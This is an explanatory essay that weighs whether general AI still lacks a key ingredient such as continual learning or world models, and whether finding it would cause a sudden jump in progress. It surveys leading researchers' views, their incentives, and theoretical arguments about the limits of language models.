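# Does General AI Still Need a New Paradigm, and Would Finding It Bring a Sudden Jump?

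## What it means to say general AI is missing an ingredient

Artificial general intelligence, or general AI, usually means an AI system that could do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do. The closest systems today are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers train mainly to predict text and then refine with further training. They power chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that write software. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means building bigger models and training them on more data with more computing power. The missing-ingredient claim is that general AI needs a capability or method that scaling present language models will not provide. Yann LeCun, Ilya Sutskever and other prominent AI researchers have made versions of it.

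Some versions of the claim that general AI is missing an ingredient call for a new paradigm, meaning a family of AI systems with a different basic architecture and way of learning. Others call only for an add-on, a component such as a memory store that supplies a capability without anyone training a new model. Under either version, the expectation that AI will leap forward as soon as someone finds the missing piece depends on several further claims, and quite different kinds of evidence bear on them.

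### How developers train a language model, and why they freeze it

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and learning, in the technical sense, means changing them. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI publication Transformer, training adjusts the weights gradually until the network gives useful output.

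Most of that change happens in pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next in the text, so a probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69 and one in a hundred gives 4.6. The training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous body of text.

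A pretrained model can continue text but is not reliably helpful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and further training adjusts its weights to make the kind they prefer more likely. Developers increasingly add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts tasks whose answers software can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. The model earns a reward for passing the check and is adjusted before trying again if it fails. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, RLVR accounts for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, although most of what a model knows still comes from pretraining.

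The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights. One practical reason for freezing them is safety testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, points out that government testers examine a fixed object, so their results stay valid until the next update. If the weights changed with every conversation, hostile users could also train the model to produce racist output, and even well-meaning users would probably erode its earlier training. Developers do update models between releases, mixing old data with new to limit this erosion, but they do it in batches and at considerable cost.

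A model whose weights are frozen can still adapt within a session by using information in the prompt. OpenAI demonstrated this ability, called in-context learning, with GPT-3 in 2020. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) describes writing an essay with a model passage by passage. The first several suggestions are bad. He then rewrites a paragraph himself and shows the model his version, and its next suggestion is good. This adaptation takes place in the context window, the text that the model can take into account at once, which in the largest models holds one to two million tokens. The adaptation is lost when the session ends. Some products save notes to a separate database and feed them back later, which helps but doesn't change the weights.

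### The capabilities in question

Continual learning means learning from new experience after deployment and retaining both the new knowledge and the old. A newly hired video editor needs constant correction in her first week. After six months she knows what the channel's audience responds to and which of her employer's instructions to take literally, and nobody had to write most of it down. A language model in the same job starts its hundredth session with the same weights it had in its first, plus any notes somebody saved. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending that student away, and giving written instructions to the next.

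How much is missing depends partly on how the ingredient is defined. The Oxford group's definition covers any model that updates its behavior in response to new observations without retraining from scratch, so a model that keeps good notes might qualify. Patel's standard is much higher, since he wants a model that learns a job as easily and quickly as a person does.

The obvious remedy, to keep training the model while people use it, runs into catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills when training on new data changes its weights. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it persists in large ones. People usually forget gradually. A common explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in fairly separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex changes slowly. Language models have no counterpart to the hippocampus, which is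 one reason many researchers suspect they are missing a component.

A world model is a system's internal model of how its environment changes, including in response to its own actions. A cook who turns down the flame before the sauce burns is using one. An AI agent with a good world model could predict the results of its options and discard the bad ones before acting. Companies also use the term for products that generate interactive video scenes, which can look right without modeling the physics accurately.

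Program synthesis means solving a task by searching for a short program that reproduces the given examples. If 2 becomes 5, 3 becomes 7 and 10 becomes 21, the search might find the rule "double the number and add one," which gives an exact answer for any new input.

A weakness in today's models does not by itself count as a missing ingredient here, because scaling might fix it. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI whom Transformer quotes, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a simple system in which a model keeps short memories in its context window and longer documentation on disk. The essay reports that this already works to a degree, and suggests that the main obstacle is probably that current models are poor at writing and using notes. If ordinary improvement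 removes that obstacle, the claim that an ingredient was missing will have been wrong, even though the weakness was real.

### Lumpy progress, discontinuities and takeoff

Progress is lumpy when it comes mostly from a few large insights and granular when it comes from many small ones. This distinction is central to the economist Robin Hanson's view of AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by a research group that studies the course of AI development, he explains why it matters for how much warning people would get. Suppose, as he does for illustration, that general AI is two centuries away on average. If it depends on a single insight that could come in any year, the chance of its coming next year is one in 200, and the standard deviation of the wait is about 200 years. If it instead depends on 100 insights that arrive one after another and take two years each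 on average, the expected wait is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 200/√100, or 20 years. Observers could also see how many steps remained.

Hanson separates the question of whether general AI is missing an ingredient from the question of whether tasks are lumpy, meaning done by one large system rather than many narrow ones. His *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) discusses Eric Drexler's proposal that many narrow services could do the work people imagine for one general agent. Powerful AI might come as a single large system even if thousands of small innovations went into it.

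AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines a discontinuity, or sudden jump, as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. It measures the size of the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. By that method, a jump in computer chess ratings in 2007 equaled a bit over five years of progress.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Fast takeoff here means months or less, and slow takeoff means years or more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose categories AI Impacts summarizes, instead uses "fast" for minutes to days, "moderate" for months or years, and "slow" for decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test: takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in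 four years means growth of about 19% a year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the present doubling time as about 25 years, which means growth of a little under 3% a year. Even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would feel extremely fast to anyone living through it.

Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, complains that people hear "slow" as "late" when people who use the term often mean "smooth." If progress is smooth, researchers can use each generation of AI to help build the next, so general AI could well arrive earlier than it would by a sudden leap. The transition's start date, speed and smoothness are separate matters.

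### Five links from a missing ingredient to a sudden jump

The inference from "something is missing" to "there will be a sudden jump" has five links:

1. Present language models lack an ingredient that scaling will not supply.
2. The ingredient is one insight.
3. Weak versions of it are not useful earlier.
4. Finding it yields a large gain.
5. Developers can put it to use quickly.

Someone 70% confident in each link, given the ones before it, would give the whole chain a probability of about 17%. The probability of a jump would be higher, because there are other routes to one. Several insights could together produce a jump if none was useful until all were in place. AI systems that speed up AI research could also bring a fast takeoff without any missing ingredient. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, since each step would be only a little faster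 than the one before, though it might look much like one from outside.

Continual learning shows how the first link can hold while the rest fail. Suppose that notes never suffice, and that a model has to change its weights to learn a job as the video editor did. Then something is missing. But suppose also that the remedy has three parts, which different groups work out over several years: a way to choose which experiences to train on, a way to protect old skills, and a safety test cheap enough to run after every update. The first product to use any of these learns a client's style but forgets it within a month, and editors pay for it because it still works better than notes. Each later release is somewhat better, but customers adopt it slowly because maintaining separate weights for every client is expensive. Models eventually learn on the job, so the people who said something was missing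 were right, but the improvement is gradual, with no identifiable jump.

The evidence on whether an ingredient is missing should come mainly from theory and controlled experiments. A proof that a type of system cannot do something would be strong evidence if the proof's assumptions matched real systems. Experiments can show whether a deficit persists or shrinks as models grow. Experts can help locate the suspected gap, but they disagree, and a researcher's hunch about what scaling will never do is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

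The claim that the ingredient is one insight relies more on the history of technology and, to some extent, on biology. AI Impacts found the argument for a single simple algorithm weak. It would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think intelligence is unusually simple compared with other inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. Its analysis first appeared in 2018, before GPT-3, so the conclusion needs checking against later developments. Hanson told the group that his view would be influenced by important architectural differences between human and other primate brains, and by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

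Deployed systems are the best place to look for useful weak versions. Christiano argues generally, as Astral Codex Ten relates it, that whoever can build an impressive thing now could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, and that people would have found it useful too. There are exceptions, such as AI Impacts' example of half a word processor, which is no use to a writer. Patel accepts that continual learning is missing and expects "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once someone solves it, but he also expects broken early versions first, because AI companies have an incentive to release innovations quickly. These two expectations conflict somewhat, because the more useful the early versions are, the less the final one can add.

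How much a proposed ingredient adds depends on what is measured. Experiments can compare otherwise similar models with and without it, but technical scores and economic value don't necessarily rise together. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve steadily until one can reach the next island. The engineering improves without a sudden jump, but the change for the people on board is large.

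How quickly a new method comes into use depends on hardware, retraining and adoption. If companies already own enough chips to run the method at full scale (a "compute overhang"), it could spread quickly. Software is also easy to copy, and Patel adds that copies of a model that learned on the job could pool what they learned. AI Impacts argues that new software usually replaces something only slightly worse, so copying can amplify a jump but is unlikely to create one. Making an idea work also takes time. Patel observes that training models on checkable mathematics and coding problems sounds simple in hindsight, yet roughly two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first model built around that kind of reasoning. An add-on to existing models could avoid much of that delay, while a new architecture would need its own training runs.

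## What leading researchers say is missing

Researchers who think AI still lacks something it needs to become general mostly describe the same weakness. Language models know far more than any person, but they are much worse than people at learning a new skill from little experience and using it in unfamiliar situations. These researchers disagree about how much would have to change to fix this.

### Additions to a language model

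Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposes a fairly modest change. In Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview recorded at Davos in January, he suggests that general AI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs." His candidates are continual learning, better memory, context windows that keep only what matters, and better long-term planning. He thinks scaling could supply all of these but probably won't. He is sure that large general-purpose models will be part of the final system, and is unsure only whether they will be all of it.

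By mid-2026, in a podcast interview that Transformer quotes, Hassabis gave a roughly 50% chance that "there's still one or two big ideas left." Otherwise, he said, existing techniques might get there "with some innovation." He counts a good deal of invention as part of scaling, so even this second outcome would involve more than buying chips. His standard for general AI is also unusually high, since it includes producing a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, and matching human physical skill. Someone with a lower standard could accept his whole list and still think that nothing essential is missing.

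Another group of researchers wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued for it. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, made a related argument on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024. He said that language models mostly apply patterns memorized in training, and that general intelligence needs program synthesis with a neural network guiding the search. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a dense net, and that more data makes the mesh finer but always leaves holes. He thinks that because a model's weights are fixed after training, it can only recombine what it has stored, and that truly new ideas require a symbolic procedure that can revise its own concepts.

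Cao's evidence is thin so far. His company says its platform proposed a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing when asked for a strong, light and flexible sheet. Transformer's reporter and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades.

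A much harder case for Cao came in late November 2026, when Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. If the result stands, it is hard to maintain that language models only rearrange what they have read. Neurosymbolic researchers could reply that a proof checker is itself a symbolic component. Hassabis might not be persuaded either, since he told Kantrowitz that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one.

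### New ways of training

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist before starting Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he says that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people," which he regards as the fundamental problem. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. It introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, it brings back the first. Yet the same models score well on hard tests. He suspects that companies choose reinforcement learning tasks that resemble those tests, and that models apply little of what they learn to other work. He compares the models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters every known technique. He thinks a second student, who practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well, will probably have the better career.

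People might learn quickly only because evolution gave them a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, so he doesn't treat teenagers learning to drive in about ten hours as strong evidence. That weakens a popular comparison, which Transformer also makes, between a new driver's 50 supervised hours and the more than 200 million miles that Waymo's self-driving system has traveled. He considers mathematics and programming better evidence because our ancestors did neither, yet people learn both reliably. This suggests to him that people have a better learning method, not just better built-in knowledge.

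Adam Marblestone, another former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may simply be better at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world." That advantage would hardly help an AI that predicts how proteins fold. Mathematics seems to support Sutskever's view, but not decisively, because people developed it and worked out how to teach it.

Sutskever has opinions about what the better method is but declined to share them, saying companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. He did discuss value functions, which estimate how well a task is going so that a learner can get feedback before the task ends. He expects them to make training more efficient, but says anything they can do can also be done without them, but more slowly. One possible obstacle he mentions is that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume.

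In the interview, Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to an "age of research." He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do, and expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out." Many people took this to mean that scaling was finished. Three days later, according to The Decoder (2025), he clarified on X that scaling would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The revised claim is more cautious and harder to test, since continued progress no longer counts against it.

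Patel finds evidence for a similar view in how AI companies spend money. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that they pay suppliers to build practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. This effort would be largely wasted if models were about to learn such things on the job. Patel agrees that, for common tools, teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it, but he thinks most jobs depend on skills specific to a workplace. He recalls a dinner with a biologist whose work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher who said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares slides differently, so somebody would have to build a new training process for each one, and then another for the next small task.

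This is a good argument that the companies do not expect human-like learning very soon. It is weaker evidence that such learning needs a new method, because a company that expected scaling to provide it in three years would still want a product to sell in the meantime.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expects a "major update to how we do algorithms for LLMs." He estimates, according to Transformer, that continual learning is "three or four or five" big papers away. On Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said general AI was about a decade away. Bing Liu of the University of Illinois Chicago, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, seems less hopeful. He says a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from whatever it encounters, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. He thinks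 nobody has demonstrated this.

### Replacing the language model

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026, wants to build AI without human data. In an April 2025 essay, he and his former teacher Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI should learn mainly from its own experience. That September, Sutton told Patel that language models were a dead end because they imitate people and have no goals of their own in the world. Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build systems that learn by trial and error from the start.

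Silver's main precedent is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that beat the leading chess engine Stockfish without studying any human games. But most work, unlike chess, offers neither unlimited practice nor a clear result. Hassabis, who oversaw that research, told Kantrowitz that it "remains to be seen" whether such techniques will carry over to real-world problems. Silver is betting that experience leads to superintelligence, but this doesn't require language models to fail. In announcing his company, he wrote that generative language, video and code "will succeed in my absence."

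Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, does not expect language models to reach human-level intelligence. He called the idea "complete BS" in a lecture on April 1, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He thinks the missing ingredient is a world model used for planning, and says almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions.

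LeCun's view long predates his company. *From language models to world models* (Chatellier, 2026) summarizes a 2022 paper in which LeCun proposed a single world model that an AI system would configure for each task, so that knowledge gained in one could help with another. In his example, a self-driving system might need thousands of trials to learn that taking a corner too fast ends badly, while a person can foresee the skid. The paper calls designing and training such a model the main obstacle to real progress in AI "over the coming decades." LeCun told the Brown audience that in five years the field might, at best, be convinced that it was on a good path.

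Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor who led the creation of the ImageNet image database, is often grouped with LeCun. She co-founded World Labs to work on what she calls spatial intelligence, roughly the ability to understand and act in three-dimensional space. In a 2025 post that Chatellier quotes, she calls it "the next frontier of AI." Her claim is weaker than LeCun's because it would be true if someone attached a good spatial model to a language model. It could be true even if language models reached general AI, by most definitions, without a spatial model.

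| Who | When | What is missing | How large a change | Expected date of general AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | January to mid-2026 | Continual learning, memory, planning | About even odds that one or two big ideas remain | 5 to 10 years, as of January 2026 |
| Marcus | Over many years | Explicit symbols and rules | Hybrid of neural network and symbolic system | No firm date |
| Cao | 2026 | Concepts that the system can revise | Symbolic procedure joined to a language model | None given |
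| Chollet | June 2024 | Program synthesis | Program search guided by a neural network | No firm date |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Continual learning, among other things | Several major papers | About a decade |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Reliable generalization | New principle of learning | 5 to 20 years, for a human-like learner |
| Patel | December 2025 | Continual learning | Many successive improvements | One or two decades |
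| Sutton | September 2025 | Goals and learning from experience | New way of learning, without imitation | No firm date |
| Silver | April 2026 | Learning from experience | Reinforcement learning without human data | None given |
| LeCun | April 2026 | World models for planning | New architecture | More than 5 years |
| Li | 2025 | Spatial intelligence | New kind of model, perhaps alongside language models | None given |
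| Amodei | August 2025 to January 2026 | Nothing he expects to be especially hard | Continued progress on the present path | 2026 or 2027 |

Sutskever comes closest to saying that one insight is missing, since he speaks of "some machine learning principle." Hassabis allows for two big ideas, and Karpathy expects several papers for continual learning alone. The proposals also conflict. Silver would discard the human text that Hassabis considers indispensable, so they cannot both be right. That so many leading researchers think something is missing is therefore better evidence of a real weakness than of any particular remedy. They also did not all reach their views independently. Silver studied under Sutton, and Sutskever credited Patel with championing continual learning more than others had.

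### The view that the present approach is enough

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reasons mainly from the trend. In a remark collected in *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), he says that if you "eyeball the rate" at which capabilities are improving, it looks as though general AI will arrive by 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 he said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems," and his colleague Sholto Douglas later predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer reports that this left people wondering whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't. Mowshowitz argues that language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. He may well be right, but that concerns their impact, not whether they would be general AI.

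A reader replying to *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argues in more detail that if continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the present pace, an AI that could do nearly all the coding and analyze experiments fairly well might compress most of that into one to three years. The reader also suggests judging a whole organization of AI agents rather than a single model. Thousands of copies could notice which skills they lacked, build practice tasks and retrain themselves. They might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn most jobs faster, because so many of them would be collecting it. The reader concedes that this would not work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practice a thousand times.

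Patel had already rejected the first part of this. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover an algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. That seems too hasty, since a system could be bad at picking up a job and still be good at designing and running experiments. By November 2026 there was some sign of the acceleration the reader had in mind. In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's filing for its public share offering, which warns that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Companies have legal reasons to disclose anything that might happen, so the warning is not a measurement of progress. If it proves accurate, though, an ingredient could really be missing without causing much delay.

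Hassabis appears to hold a conditional version of this view. According to a summary on the website Stellar Moments, he and Amodei discussed on a Davos panel in January 2026 whether AI could improve itself without human involvement. One conclusion was that world models and continual learning become critical if it cannot.

*AGI, ASI, A*I* points out that anyone who said around the release of GPT-4 that nothing more was needed would have missed reasoning models and tool use. But developers built both on top of language models. This fits Hassabis's expectation that language models will be added to much better than LeCun's expectation that they will be a dead end.

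The laboratories are working on new approaches as well as scaling. Hassabis has described DeepMind's effort as about half scaling and half new ideas. OpenAI recently hired Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The publication Transformer reports that his job is to study new architectures.

### A survey of the field

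In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The report included a survey of 475 respondents, mostly academics. About 76% said scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general AI.

The survey is useful because it reaches well beyond the handful of people who appear on podcasts. But the respondents chose to take part, academics have less access to the newest systems than researchers at the large laboratories do, and the survey predates the models of 2026. The wording is also broad enough that Hassabis, who thinks language models will be central to general AI, and LeCun, who thinks they are a dead end, could both have answered "unlikely" in January 2026. The result shows that most respondents doubted scaling alone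 would be enough, but not that most expected a new paradigm, much less a single missing insight.

### Who stands to gain

Several of these researchers have raised money on the claim that something is missing. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have each raised over $1 billion, and World Labs raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Transformer notes that AMI has no plans to generate revenue and that Ineffable has no product. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model company "to raise funding."

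SSI had raised $3 billion by the time of Sutskever's interview. Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* reports that Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026, and argues that it would not have done so unless it was reasonably certain that the work was making progress. This is weak evidence because, as the Israeli newspaper Globes observes in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, SSI will probably return the money by buying Nvidia's processors. Globes also relays claims that SSI has a model that updates its weights while it reads. These claims come from unnamed experts and from a researcher's post about an anonymous company, so they should count for very little until SSI publishes something that others can test.

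The companies scaling language models have a larger stake in the opposite answer. Quartz describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as investing tens of billions of dollars in the approach LeCun rejects, and calls world models a side bet by comparison. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, which it did in November 2026 according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Amodei's confidence may be sincere, but investors would have been much less interested in a company whose chief executive thought its main product was a dead end.

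Hassabis's view is notable because he runs a laboratory that is scaling language models and still thinks more ideas may be needed. But the view also partly serves his interests. He told Kantrowitz that DeepMind's "deep and rich research bench" lets it pursue scaling and new ideas at once. That gives Google an advantage if new ideas are needed. LeCun published his proposal years before he had a company to fund, so his interests do not explain why he believes it, though they may affect how strongly he argues for it.

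### Track records and changes of mind

LeCun has been right against the majority before. According to Quartz, he championed neural networks in the 1980s, when much of the field had moved on. He has also been wrong about what language models could learn. In a January 2022 podcast interview, he doubted that any amount of text would teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, but chatbots soon got this right. Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He can fairly point out that developers have since attached calculators, code interpreters and other symbolic tools to their models, but the networks themselves also kept improving.

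The optimists have also gotten dates wrong. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months. That did not happen on schedule, but he was right about the direction. By early 2026 the publication Transformer was writing that language models had "taken over software engineering."

Hassabis's predicted dates for general AI have moved back and forth. In January 2025 he said it was probably three to five years away, and he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing. A year later he told Kantrowitz five to ten years, while the Stellar Moments summary of the Davos panel reports that he gave a 50% chance by the end of the decade. The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*, a newsletter summary of a later interview, gives a shorter range. Some of this variation may come from the summaries, and some from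 what he was counting as general AI each time. His list of missing capabilities has changed much less, and still included planning and memory in 2026.

Sutskever's change of mind probably deserves more weight than most. He helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, and Xataka credits him with the idea that steadily scaling up would bring enormous gains. He was right about that when many people were not, and he has no obvious attachment to the older approaches to AI that scaling displaced. Hassabis thinks Sutskever overstates the break, and replies in Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) that "we never left the age of research."

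In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel writes that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. Solving general understanding, learning from a few examples or reasoning had each seemed enough to produce general AI, but models improved at all three without becoming general AI. He concludes that his earlier definition was too narrow. He expects to feel the same way in 2030, when continual learning has made good progress but other missing abilities have become apparent. Patel does offer a test, which is whether AI can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. Without a test, a critic could say that his claim can never be wrong because he can always add to the list of missing abilities.

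## Arguments from theory that language models cannot get there

Most researchers who think something is missing base that view on failures they have seen in models. A few argue from how language models work that scaling could never fix the problem. If one of these arguments were sound, we would know that something is missing without waiting for experiments.

### Copying a learner without copying its learning

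The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, starts with systems that clearly learn continually, including AlphaZero, the human brain and the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error. Each has a way of choosing what to do now and a separate rule for permanently changing itself to do better later. New learning builds on old, and the process can run from random play to expertise. Byrnes thinks people who discuss language models often use "continual learning" to mean something much less demanding, which is not losing track of information. He argues that no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old grows into a leading expert.

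His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A continual learner improves by changing its weights over a very large number of steps, each building on earlier ones.
2. Imitation training produces a network that predicts what the learner will do next. Developers then freeze that network.
3. To keep improving as the learner would, the frozen network would have to simulate the learner's weight changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing its input.
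4. No practical network can do this for millions of steps.
5. Imitation can therefore copy what a learner does at a given stage, but not the process that carries it to later stages.

Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate a deep Q network while the network learns the Atari game Breakout over a million steps. Byrnes thinks that the transformer, once its weights are frozen, would not keep improving over the next ten million moves and discover strategies the network never used, even with every move in its context window. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would succeed because it could search every possible program and find the network's own learning algorithm, whereas a transformer can only find the closest match among its own possible configurations.

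The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is a judgment about what is practical, not a theorem. Byrnes supports it by pointing to the structure of transformers, which process text in layers. Nothing computed in a high layer can reach a lower one during the same pass, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps of reasoning a transformer can take before it has to produce a token.

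Byrnes illustrates this with an experiment that nobody has run, in which developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training data and then put several textbooks on the subject in its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions the books don't directly answer, because it would have to make sense of the whole subject again for every token. A student might need weeks or months with the same books, but her brain would change as she learned, and the early chapters would become easy.

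Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write down an explanation and start its next pass from there. This removes the limit on the total number of dependent steps, which is a large part of why reasoning models work. Byrnes answers that the notes only add to the textbook, and that the model still has only one pass in which to understand them. One of his readers replied that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and to try a different explanation when one didn't help. Neither side has shown that it is right. Byrnes makes a good case that learning a deep new subject this way would be very inefficient, but not that it would be impossible. He concedes that a model could in principle emulate any computer through its context window, though he considers this irrelevant in practice.

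Byrnes calls his point narrow and asks readers not to conclude that language models are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He accepts that in-context learning can reproduce a small number of weight-update steps, so the disagreement is partly about how long the process can run. He imagines sealing a group of human geniuses in a data center. Future language models might match what those people could do in a minute, he says, but not the new sciences and schools of philosophy they would produce in 100 years.

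One objection is that today's models are not pure imitators, since RLVR can reinforce strategies that nobody demonstrated. This is a good objection to premise 2 as a description of current models, but it doesn't affect premise 4, because developers freeze the weights again once RLVR ends. Byrnes says this is why he holds the broader view that no kind of training can teach a frozen network to learn continually in his sense. RLVR might still help with more modest kinds of learning. A developer could have a model write notes on one task, give it those notes for a second task, and reward it for succeeding at both. Such training might be enough for the video editor's job, even if it would never be enough to invent linear algebra.

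Another objection is that researchers have already used imitation to teach networks how to learn. In work on "algorithm distillation," they train a transformer on records of another system's learning and report that the transformer picks up the ability to learn. Byrnes thinks this confuses learning a skill from a teacher with learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss might win in two, but only because the friend has already found the boss's weak point. He suggests ending the training records well before the teacher reaches its best performance, then checking whether the student outperforms everything in them. A reader who had cited one of these papers against him eventually agreed that its main graph didn't show the student doing so.

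Another reader offered a small counterexample. He trained a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, to imitate an algorithm that chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training records were 50 steps long, and he reported that the network kept learning successfully until step 100. This suggests that imitation can probably teach some learning rules, but this algorithm only has to keep a simple tally for each machine, and how complicated a rule imitation can teach is an open question.

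The reply that matters most for forecasting is that developers could write an outer loop, meaning software that repeatedly collects a model's experiences, selects the useful ones and updates the weights. Byrnes accepts this reply, and by the standard of his post the loop would be genuine continual learning because the weights would change. He doubts that a closed group of language models could get useful new concepts into their own weights this way, but the imitation argument doesn't support that doubt. Experiments on updating weights are much better evidence about whether they could.

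### Compounding errors

Language models are autoregressive, which means they produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. LeCun argues that this makes long answers unreliable. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he defines e as the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1−e)^n, which falls exponentially as n grows. He says training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, so language models would have to stop being autoregressive.

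If e is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of being entirely correct. At 10,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 22,000. But if the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.0001, and the 1,000-token answer has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct.

The algebra in the error-compounding argument is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the argument's three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. LeCun acknowledged in a March 2024 interview that independence is "a very strong assumption" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

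Clustered errors spoil fewer answers than the same number of independent errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each and makes 1,000 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 37% of the answers have no errors. If they come in bursts of ten, there are 100 bursts, and about 90% of the answers have no errors. The success rate still falls exponentially with answer length, but more slowly.

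Some tokens are also riskier than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context. These include factual claims and logical connectives, while local grammar largely determines the rest. In the paper's model, success depends mainly on the number of these context-dependent tokens.

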